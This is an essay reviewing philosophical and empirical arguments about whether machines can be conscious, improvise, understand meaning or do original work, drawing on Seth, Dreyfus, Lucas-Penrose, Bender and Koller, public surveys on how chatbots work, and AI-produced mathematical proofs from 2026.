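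In *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), the Vienna philosopher Johannes Jaeger compares replacing a brain's neurons with devices to replacing the rotting planks of the ship of Theseus one by one. A plank has a fixed shape and job, and the Athenians could do the work in dry dock. But what a neuron does depends on its history and surroundings, so nobody can list all its functions and check that a device has them. A surgeon also can't switch the brain off during the replacement. Jaeger wants to see the experiment done before believing its result.

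These critics are probably right that no device could match a neuron perfectly, but a perfect match may not be necessary. Brains keep working through fevers, coffee and the death of some of their cells. A device whose errors were smaller than these disturbances should leave a person's behaviour much the same. Cochlear implants already replace some sensory cells, though crudely. They stimulate the hearing nerve with at most about two dozen electrodes in place of thousands of cells, yet many users can follow a telephone conversation. But the implant sends its signals to a living brain, so it is weaker evidence about replacing the brain cells involved in thinking.

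The argument is about consciousness, and performance isn't in question because the devices preserve behaviour by definition. If Cao and Jaeger are right, engineers can't copy a brain cell by cell, which is a problem for people who hope to upload their minds, but doesn't stop anyone from building a capable machine to another design. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only that it is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and haven't ruled out other kinds of theory. It is also unclear why AGI would need a perfect model of the brain, since a calculator can do sums without a model of a person doing them.

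### Brains without separate software

Seth's main argument is that the brain may contain no program that could be extracted and run elsewhere. A program can move between computers because engineers keep software and hardware separate. Brains have no such division. Chemical signals spread through the tissue, the wiring changes with use, and the processes that keep each neuron alive also affect when it fires. This matters because ordinary AI could be conscious only if consciousness consists of running the right computations and those computations can run on silicon.

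Seth supports this with an argument about energy that draws on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Keeping software independent of hardware takes a lot of energy, because the machine must constantly correct errors so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little power, about 20 watts in humans, so Seth doubts that they work this way. Hinton calls the lower-energy alternative "mortal computation", because whatever such a machine has learned is lost when it breaks.

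In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a computer version of evolution to configure chips whose circuits can be rearranged. Some of the resulting designs depended on where their parts sat in relation to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room, a problem Thompson tried to solve by evolving circuits in fridges at different settings. His best-known circuit distinguished a high tone from a low one by a method that depended on its particular chip, but an ordinary program can do that task on any computer. The same could be true of brains. Perhaps a mathematician's way of finding a proof can't be separated from her cells, but a machine may find the proof in a different way.

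Seth argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness and that life might matter too. He starts from the theory that the brain builds experiences out of its predictions. He thinks this machinery evolved mainly to keep the body alive, by predicting and adjusting things like blood pressure, and that emotions are roughly how the adjusting feels. Even single cells work to stay alive by constantly rebuilding themselves, a property biologists call autopoiesis. A car factory doesn't have it, because it makes cars and not itself. Seth therefore suspects that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This makes his biological naturalism stricter than Searle's, but he doesn't claim to have proved it, and he allows that conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

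In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. For example, engineers can build a robot that predicts its battery level and goes to recharge. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and unexpected abilities in very simple systems as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Even if human consciousness grew out of regulating a body, other kinds might have a different origin.

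Block asks in the title of a 2025 paper whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. When he discussed it with Carroll, he disagreed with Seth about what matters. Block cares about mechanisms, and would accept a different substance if it supported the same mechanism. Gears, relays and electronic circuits can all add, and the choice among them makes no difference to addition, but it might to consciousness. His main candidate for a mechanism that might matter is the way brains pass signals electrically within cells and mostly chemically between them. He says comb jellies once had a purely electrical nervous system and never led to more complex animals. That is a single lineage, and at best it bears on how complex animals evolve. Engineers have built very complex machines that are purely electronic. Block calls the idea speculation, and thinks a biological requirement for consciousness is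 about as plausible as the lack of one.

Seth does raise the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on biological processes that no computer can imitate well enough, which would limit what machines can do. To test this, researchers would need a task that requires such a process. The computer scientist Andrea Roli, Jaeger and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman have proposed one.

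### Finding new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can reach general intelligence, even with unlimited computing power. The task they have in mind is improvising. A person with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with tape. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or something to crack coconuts on. They call such opportunities affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. The argument goes roughly like this:

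1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list an object's uses in advance, and no use follows logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only work out what follows from the categories it starts with.
4. Only organisms, which have to keep themselves alive, have goals of their own, and without goals nothing counts as useful.
5. So no algorithm can be generally intelligent.

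One argument holds that a robot can't work out for itself which of its discoveries matter. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to do it with. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But on this argument, the robot would have no way to tell that this discovery matters and that being able to push the block to the left doesn't. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) extends the argument and claims that every organism, even a bacterium, can pick out what is relevant, and that no algorithm can fully capture how.

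Few would deny that general intelligence includes improvising, or that nobody can list every use of an engine block, but people find uses without a list. Roli and colleagues concede that an algorithm could work out that an engine block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as a discovery, because the answer was already implicit in the program. But people also know these facts before they think of using the block this way, and language models learn a great many such facts in training.

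Even if an algorithm can't leave a predefined space of possibilities, this restricts it less than it sounds. All possible pages of text also form a predefined space. If a page has 3,000 characters, chosen from a set of 100, there are 100³⁰⁰⁰ possible pages, and they include every new use for an engine block that a person will ever describe on one page. The hard part for a program that writes text is picking out the good pages, and programs can get better at that.

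Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that neural networks learn their own categories, and answer that designers still choose the data and the measure of success. That is true, but people didn't choose their own measures of success either, since evolution gave them a liking for sugar and a fear of heights. Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's output depends entirely on its input, with no contribution from an internal history. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model does have an internal history, in the billions of numbers that its training has set.

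Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Perhaps only living things can, but a plumber can improvise a repair to a leak that matters only to the customer, and an AI system can likewise take its goal from a user. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* criticises the broader idea that mind and life are the same thing. Read strongly, that idea rules out artificial minds simply because they lack the right biology, which doesn't help researchers who want to find out what artificial systems can do.

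Roli and colleagues also consider whether any test could tell a real organism from an algorithm that imitates one. They admit that if none could, their argument "may be of no practical importance", though they argue that their theory of organisms still explains more than the alternative. That might be a good reason for biologists to adopt the theory, but it doesn't show that an imitation would be worse at solving problems, such as finding a new way to open a coconut.

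*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) has since tested ten language models on almost exactly this ability, with tasks that require using an object in an unusual way, such as cutting open a taped box with a key. Its roughly 14,000 tasks draw on 4,000 objects and more than 150,000 notes on what their parts can do. Models could often pick a plausible object, but scores fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and the property that makes it work. Increasing model size soon brought little further improvement. The GPT-5 models, which are strong at logic, found fewer new uses than the open model Qwen3-32B.

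The same team ran a harder version with pictures in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026). Models looked at a scene, chose which objects and parts to inspect more closely, and answered. The best model got less than 25% right. The models focused on eye-catching objects, ignored the part that mattered, or described features that weren't in the picture.

These scores fit the prediction that algorithms are bad at improvising, but other results don't fit the explanation. The team trained open models on 868 separate tasks and tested them on 333 new ones, and in the best case the score more than doubled. Training shouldn't have helped so much if algorithms were inherently incapable of improvising. The researchers had also used language models to help write the notes on what each object can do, including the unusual uses in the tasks. Roli and colleagues could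 say that those uses were implicit in the models' training data, but by that standard a lot of human improvisation isn't new either.

Some robots have also coped with unfamiliar objects. In March 2025 Google DeepMind showed a robot that put a toy basketball through a small hoop when someone asked for a "slam dunk", although its training hadn't included those objects. A month later the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data. Physical Intelligence's robots made many mistakes, and neither company's robots invented a tool, but both used general knowledge from text and images to work out what to do with things they hadn't encountered before. Roli and colleagues had expected a robot in that position to depend on luck.

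### Thinking with a body

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) disputes the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She notes that the brain structures people use for thinking are extensively linked to those they use for sensing and moving. People also describe abstract things in bodily terms, as when they speak of grasping an idea or feeling close to a friend. She argues that emotions and social biases help make clear thinking possible, though they may look like obstacles to it. Human intelligence seems tightly integrated, and she thinks it isn't clear that reasoning can be separated from the rest of it. She therefore doubts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips.

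Mitchell's argument is about what machines can do. If she is right, a machine without a body, feelings and a social life might never reach human-level intelligence. She claims only that nobody has shown that intelligence can be separated from these things.

Some of the evidence that thinking depends on the body has weakened. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported an experiment in which people moved a hand toward or away from themselves to indicate whether a sentence made sense. They answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement toward themselves for a sentence about receiving something. Eighteen laboratories later repeated one version of the experiment, and none found a reliable effect.

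Evidence that has held up better comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described a patient he called Elliot. Elliot lost most of his emotional reactions after an operation to remove a brain tumour. His scores on intelligence tests stayed high, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he lost his job and his marriage. His case supports Mitchell's view that people need emotion to make good decisions, but it also shows that the kind of reasoning intelligence tests measure can survive without much emotion.

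The argument is harder to extend from people to machines, because evidence about human thinking shows that one kind of intelligence grew out of a body, but there may be other ways to become intelligent. Language models are a good test, because they have no bodies and learned about physical and social life mostly from what people wrote. In 2021 Mitchell could say that nobody knew how to capture common sense in a machine. Chatbots now handle most everyday questions about what happens when a glass tips over or why a friend has stopped replying, and Jones and Bergen found that one could pass for a person in conversation.

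Machines that have to move around have made slower progress. Mitchell's paper opens with the self-driving cars that companies promised for 2020 and failed to deliver. Waymo's driverless taxis passed ten million paid trips in 2025, all in areas the company had mapped in advance. If AI does need experience of the physical world, engineers can give it cameras, wheels and hands, and Mitchell's argument gives no reason to think that its body would have to be alive.

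## The belief that a computer only does what it is told

People's expectations of AI depend on what they think a machine is, as well as what they think a mind is. Someone who believes a computer can only fetch stored answers or follow instructions will expect little of AI, whatever they think about consciousness or living bodies. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults in the United States how chatbots work. They published the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?*

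### What people think happens inside a chatbot

Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots answer questions by writing text, but far fewer knew how they do it. Asked what a tool like ChatGPT does when it responds to a prompt, 45% thought it was "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten replies, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer. Only 28% correctly answered that it was guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it had learned.

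With four options, random picks would have been right 25% of the time, so 28% is hardly better than chance. The four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that people who didn't know still had to pick an answer. The word "guessing" may also have put some people off, since a clear explanation of how a mortgage works doesn't read like a guess. But random picks wouldn't produce 45% for the database, so that answer must fit how many people already think of computers.

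Using chatbots didn't seem to help. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database. The words on the screen look the same however they are produced. On a separate question about how AI learns to write, 39% correctly said it had read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23% said people had typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates and frequent users did better on this question, and older people tended to choose the written rules.

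Two later surveys asked different questions, so neither shows whether the database belief has faded. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, 29% named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and 3% named search engines. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew that "LLM" stands for large language model.

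People don't apply the database idea consistently. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans from May 2025, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. If the two samples represent the same public, at least 15% of Americans think both that a chatbot looks up the exact answer and that it makes mistakes, perhaps because they imagine a database with errors in it.

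Each wrong answer implies a limit on what AI could ever do:

| What people think | Share | What a chatbot could never do if this were true |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Answer a question that nobody has answered before |
| It follows prewritten replies | 21% | Cope with a request its writers didn't foresee |
| A person writes each answer | 6% | Answer faster or better than a person |
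| Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% | Do anything that programmers can't explain step by step |
| People typed in millions of answers | 23% | Give a better answer than the people who typed them |

### What is wrong with these ideas

A database of answers would need an entry for every question. If people had only ten sensible choices for each word of a 30-word question, there would be 10³⁰ such questions, and all the world's computers couldn't store an answer to each. A language model is also too small to hold the text it learned from. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model consisting of 405 billion numbers, on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words, or at least 37 for every number.

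Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed that a small network can learn a method instead of a table of answers. They trained it on a kind of addition that wraps round at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and got the rest wrong. After much more training it got nearly all of them right, including the ones it had never seen. The researchers analysed the network and found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles, a method nobody had programmed into it.

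The database idea is partly true, because models sometimes reproduce famous passages and stock phrases word for word. But Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources. Developers have also connected chatbots to search engines, but the search happens outside the model, and what the model writes doesn't necessarily match what the search found (*Puzzled By ChatGPT?*, 2026). So people who think of a chatbot as a database probably expect it to be more accurate and less capable than it is.

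Older chatbots, including ELIZA and many customer-service programs, could fairly be described as following a script. Developers of language models still write instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and some add filters that replace answers on sensitive topics, but they don't write the model's answers. The program picks each word partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get differently worded replies.

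People write some of the example answers used in training. But when a model trains on problems whose answers a computer can check, nobody needs to know those answers beforehand.

Even the correct belief that a language model predicts the next word can lead people to expect too little of it. Lin criticises slogans such as "glorified autocomplete" for presenting a fact about how developers train a model as a full account of what it can do. To predict reliably what comes after "347 + 268 =", a model has to be able to add. A model's abilities also depend on the tools it can use. A language model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such access scored between 0 and 0.44, although it still produced its text by predicting one word after another.

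### Lovelace's objection

The idea that people must work out in advance everything a computer does is much older than chatbots. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, which would have been controlled by punched cards. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

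Ada Lovelace's claim was narrower than people often assume. She thought the Analytical Engine could not come up with a method for solving a problem. But people who knew the series of operations could give it a problem that nobody had solved, and she expected it to produce numbers that human calculators had got wrong or could never reach.

Turing (1950) replied to several versions of the objection that a computer only does what it is told. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he responded by asking how people can be sure that their own original work didn't come from teaching or from well-known principles. To the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, he replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact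 instantly knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out consequences, which is what people need computers for, would be worthless.

Turing also asked how a machine can change its rules by learning if fixed rules determine everything it does. He answered that the rules that change are more modest and hold only temporarily. A language model fits this description because people write its training procedure but not the numbers that training sets. People can therefore instruct a machine to learn something they do not know how to do themselves.

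By 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that adjusted how it judged positions as it played, and it learned to play better than he did. Yet in 1960 he still insisted that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in. The program's moves did follow from his code and its practice games, but he hadn't known those moves and couldn't have found them himself at the board.

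Turing thought people reached such beliefs by generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one job and were useless for any other. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. The comparison still explains a lot, because decades of using cash machines and spreadsheets give a person good evidence about those tools but little about what other machines can do.

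The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) grants that the question may now sound redundant, but argues that Lovelace's point about originality still matters for machines that learn. It does, because a machine can surprise people without being original, just as dice can.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher John Lucas (1961) tried to prove that following rules gives machines a limit that people do not have. He wrote that almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts but hesitated to commit to them.

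He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system *F* that can do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers, *G*(*F*), that amounts to "*F* does not prove this statement". If *F* proved *G*(*F*), *F* would contradict itself. So *F* doesn't prove *G*(*F*), and since that is what *G*(*F*) states, *G*(*F*) is true.

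Lucas then argued as follows:

1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. So for any machine that is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement that it can't produce as true.
3. People can see that this statement is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if the argument works, no one could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human, even in principle. The argument would therefore rule out more than machine consciousness.

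The physicist Roger Penrose later applied the argument to a person's own reasoning. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out his version in steps. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures everything a mathematician can work out. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so *F* must be sound. Then *F′*, which is *F* plus the assumption that she is *F*, must be sound too, so she can see that *G*(*F′*) is true. But *F′* can't prove *G*(*F′*), although it should contain everything she can work out on that assumption. Penrose concluded that no such *F* exists.

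The standard objection is aimed at the step where people see that the statement is true. Someone who follows Gödel's proof learns only this:

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G(F) \text{ is true}$$

*F* can prove that as well. To drop the "if", a person has to know that *F* is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent *F* can't prove its own consistency. The argument therefore works only if people can establish their own consistency, which *F* can't do. Nobody has proved their own consistency, and most people hold some beliefs that contradict each other. Experts can't simply see whether a system is consistent either. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out a contradiction in it.

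Turing had made a similar reply eleven years before Lucas's paper. He accepted that every machine has limits of this kind, but noted that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He added that a person who outwits one machine hasn't outwitted them all, since another may be cleverer.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed that the same kind of argument works on people, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Anyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This doesn't show that his mind is weaker than other people's.

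Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that people might be machines without knowing which ones. If so, they couldn't write down the statement that is supposed to show they aren't machines. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls Lucas's argument "a thoroughly dead horse". Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve.

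Even if this argument succeeded, we could infer little from it about what to expect from AI. It applies to consistent systems, but a language model makes mistakes and contradicts itself, as people do. The statement that a machine can't prove is also a peculiar one about that machine, and failing to prove it wouldn't stop the machine from doing physics or most of mathematics.

### Skills that nobody can write down

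In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy, and he expanded the case in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that human skill doesn't consist of following rules, so programmers can't write it down as rules.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described how people learn to drive. Beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice they stop consulting the rules and change gear by feel. When experts are asked for their rules, they can only recall the ones beginners use. The brothers argued that a program that follows those rules may be competent but won't be expert.

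Rules also cannot cover every situation. Turing's example was a traffic light that shows red and green together because of a fault. A driver might decide that it is safest to stop, but that decision can cause some further difficulty that the rules don't cover. Turing agreed, but denied that this shows people aren't machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as the fact that a man squeaks when someone pinches him. A body can obey laws of behaviour that nobody has written down. To show how hard such laws can be to find, he mentioned a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

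Dreyfus was largely right about written rules. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in which people typed in everyday knowledge as logical statements. After three decades and millions of statements, it had not produced a machine with common sense.

Programmers got around the problem with search and learning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, without anything like a grandmaster's feel for the board. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games, and learned by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional would almost never have chosen. Lin notes that professionals later adopted it.

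The objection to written rules does not apply to learned systems, because nobody has to write their rules. Dreyfus recognised this, and by the 1990s he was arguing instead that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared their bodies, needs and sense of what matters. Some evidence supports this. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for people to notice, and a network that had recognised the panda then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. But a machine can generalise differently from people and still solve the problem, as AlphaGo did.

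### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define form as the part of language that people can see or hear, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the link between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to get across. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because it never encounters what the form is linked to.

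They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it gets good enough at spotting patterns to cut the line and answer one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when she sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise. Finally, when a bear chases her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no idea and the bear eats her.

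Unlike Searle's Chinese room, which answers perfectly, Bender and Koller's octopus fails, so their argument predicts what machines will be unable to do. They gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Current chatbots give sensible advice about both the bear and the catapult.

One reply to Bender and Koller is that form carries a lot of information about whatever produced it. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the next move in Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, written as codes for squares, and never showed it a board or explained the rules. It learned to choose legal moves almost every time, and it also learned something about the board from form alone. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different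 position, the network chose moves that were legal in the altered position.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and ideas. Nobody learns "justice" or "prime number" by having someone point at one. This argument doesn't cover words like "red", for which pointing seems to matter.

Current systems also train on more than form. Developers give them images, let them run programs and see the results, and reward them for answers that people prefer. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, so the claim may be correct and still not apply to a modern chatbot.

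Lin also points out that "stochastic parrots", the phrase most people know from this debate, comes from a paper that was mostly about other topics, such as the harms of very large models and the sources of their data. Lin thinks models have a good deal of practical understanding but don't experience understanding as people do. Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of a speaker's intentions, so a critic can acknowledge everything chatbots can do and still deny that they mean anything by what they say.

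### Two proofs from 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the idea that computers only repeat what people have put in. A proof of an open problem can't be in a database, because nobody has written one yet. A computer can also check whether the proof is correct.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

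Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a bit of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite in a finite time.

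On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can blow up, under a smooth outside force. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blowup with no outside force, which they wrote with a great deal of help from AI and which a computer can also check. Terence Tao (November 2026) discussed it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

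In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A wave can focus to a sharp peak but can't stay that sharp for long, so it is smoother on average over time than at its sharpest instant. The conjecture states how much smoother. It implies two other famous conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn round in. People had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs in full detail. A small program checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it, though they do have to make sure that the theorem it proves is the one they care about.

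These results show that AI systems do more than look up stored answers or follow a script. If Buckmaster is right, the Navier–Stokes agents started from a human idea, but they still had to turn it into a complete proof. Local smoothing had been an open problem for 35 years. Earlier systems had made smaller discoveries. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs, another program scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

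These proofs also refute Lovelace's objection as she meant it. Nobody knew a series of operations that would prove either result, so nobody could have ordered a machine to carry it out. A weaker version of the objection, that the proofs followed from the models' training, their instructions and some random choices, is true, but it applies equally to a mathematician, whose proofs follow from her education, her brain and some luck.

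Dreyfus was half right. The systems succeeded by learning, which fits his view that nobody can write expertise down. But mathematics is also a skill in which people claim to rely on intuition, and a machine without a human body or human needs learned it well enough to succeed. The rules of Lean determine which steps a prover may take, but not which are worth taking. Turing wrote that choosing among the allowed steps makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner".

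The proofs do little to change logicians' assessment of Lucas and Penrose's argument. Lean is a formal system, so it has a Gödel statement that it can't prove, but neither problem depended on that statement. Anyone who concluded from Gödel's theorem that machines can't do creative mathematics was wrong, but the theorem never implied it.

Part of Bender and Koller's argument also still holds. These systems succeeded at something new, which their octopus fails to do. But developers had trained the systems on more than text, so the result doesn't test what a machine can learn from form alone. Mathematics is also an unusually easy case for a machine that handles only form, because Lean checks only form. Someone who thinks that understanding a theorem means having an inner sense of why it is true can accept both proofs and deny that any OpenAI system understood them.

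### What "original" has to mean

AI systems have done original work if "original" means that nobody had produced the thing before. If it means that the makers couldn't have predicted the result, Samuel's checkers program was original in 1959. A stricter definition, on which original work doesn't draw on earlier work, is harder to defend because no mathematician would meet it. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and a schoolchild who rediscovers a theorem unaided shows the same ability as the person who found it first.

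In the arts, the question is often who selected the work. Lin describes how the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 pictures with the image program DALL·E and chose about 20 for an exhibition. Without that kind of selection, the results can be less varied. In one experiment, readers judged stories that people wrote with AI's help to be more creative than others, but the stories were more similar to one another. In mathematics, a proof checker can do part of this selection by rejecting every wrong attempt. No program can do the same for novels, so success with proofs is only modest evidence about fields where people disagree over what is good.

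A proof checker also can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Andrew Wiles found Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book when he was ten, so he didn't invent his problem, and neither did OpenAI's agents. But he decided for himself that it was worth seven years of work, whereas the agents almost certainly worked on Navier–Stokes because people told them to. An AI system could show this kind of originality by posing new problems that mathematicians choose to work on.

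## How the definition of intelligence changes as machines improve

Someone who learns that a machine has proved a famous theorem can conclude that the machine is intelligent, or that proving theorems takes less intelligence than people thought. The AI effect is the tendency to decide that a task takes less intelligence once a machine can do it. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox". When AI researchers solve a problem, people stop counting the solution as evidence of intelligence, so the field seems to consist only of its unsolved problems.

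The computer scientist Larry Tesler became known for the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." He later said he had actually described *intelligence* as whatever machines haven't done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that once researchers work out any part of intelligence, people call it "just a computation."

Tesler's correction matters because people can stop calling something "AI" without changing their minds about intelligence. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of speech recognition, which many people stopped thinking of as AI once every phone could do it. Hawley also points out that companies now sell old statistical methods, such as fitting a curve to data, as AI.

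The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin use "AI effect" differently, to mean that after hearing about AI, people place more value on the human traits that machines lack. Someone can do this without redefining intelligence. For example, after a chatbot drafts a good contract, a lawyer might still think that drafting contracts takes intelligence but come to care more about kindness.

Arithmetic is an early example of redefinition. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone included numerical calculation among the primary mental abilities, but later test designers gave it less weight. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) links the change to calculating machines and suggests that people equate intelligence with whatever is exceptional, so a skill stops counting once almost everyone has it. The change could also be explained without wounded pride, since a skill that people rarely use is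 less useful to test. The widely used Wechsler scales still include mental arithmetic.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1958 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. A year earlier, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within a decade. It took four decades, and in 1984 a panel of experts still disagreed about whether it would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

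The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He thought that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996 and won the opening game. It had offered him a pawn in a way he thought no computer would, and he wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that this was his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He then learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would win the pawn back, so the move was not the judgment-based sacrifice it had seemed to be.

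Kasparov won his 1996 match against Deep Blue, and a New York Times reporter asked several scholars what it meant. The story also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Simon said that Deep Blue was thinking, because it could recognise useless moves and discard them. He admitted he had been wrong about how much of its strength would come from raw speed. Searle called the machine "a hunk of junk" and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared playing chess without thinking to flying without flapping one's wings. He thought music and literature were different because they require a soul.

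Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. Before the last game, the computer scientist David Gelernter argued in *How Hard Is Chess* that its success showed only that chess can be played without a mind, as calculators had shown for arithmetic. He added that a computer that wants, fears and enjoys nothing has no mind.

Hofstadter had good evidence for changing his mind about chess, though such reactions can look like excuses. As Davis points out, Deep Blue couldn't learn, had no concept of strategy and couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" Hofstadter had expected a champion program to have general intelligence. Deep Blue clearly didn't, so it was sensible to conclude that chess doesn't require it.

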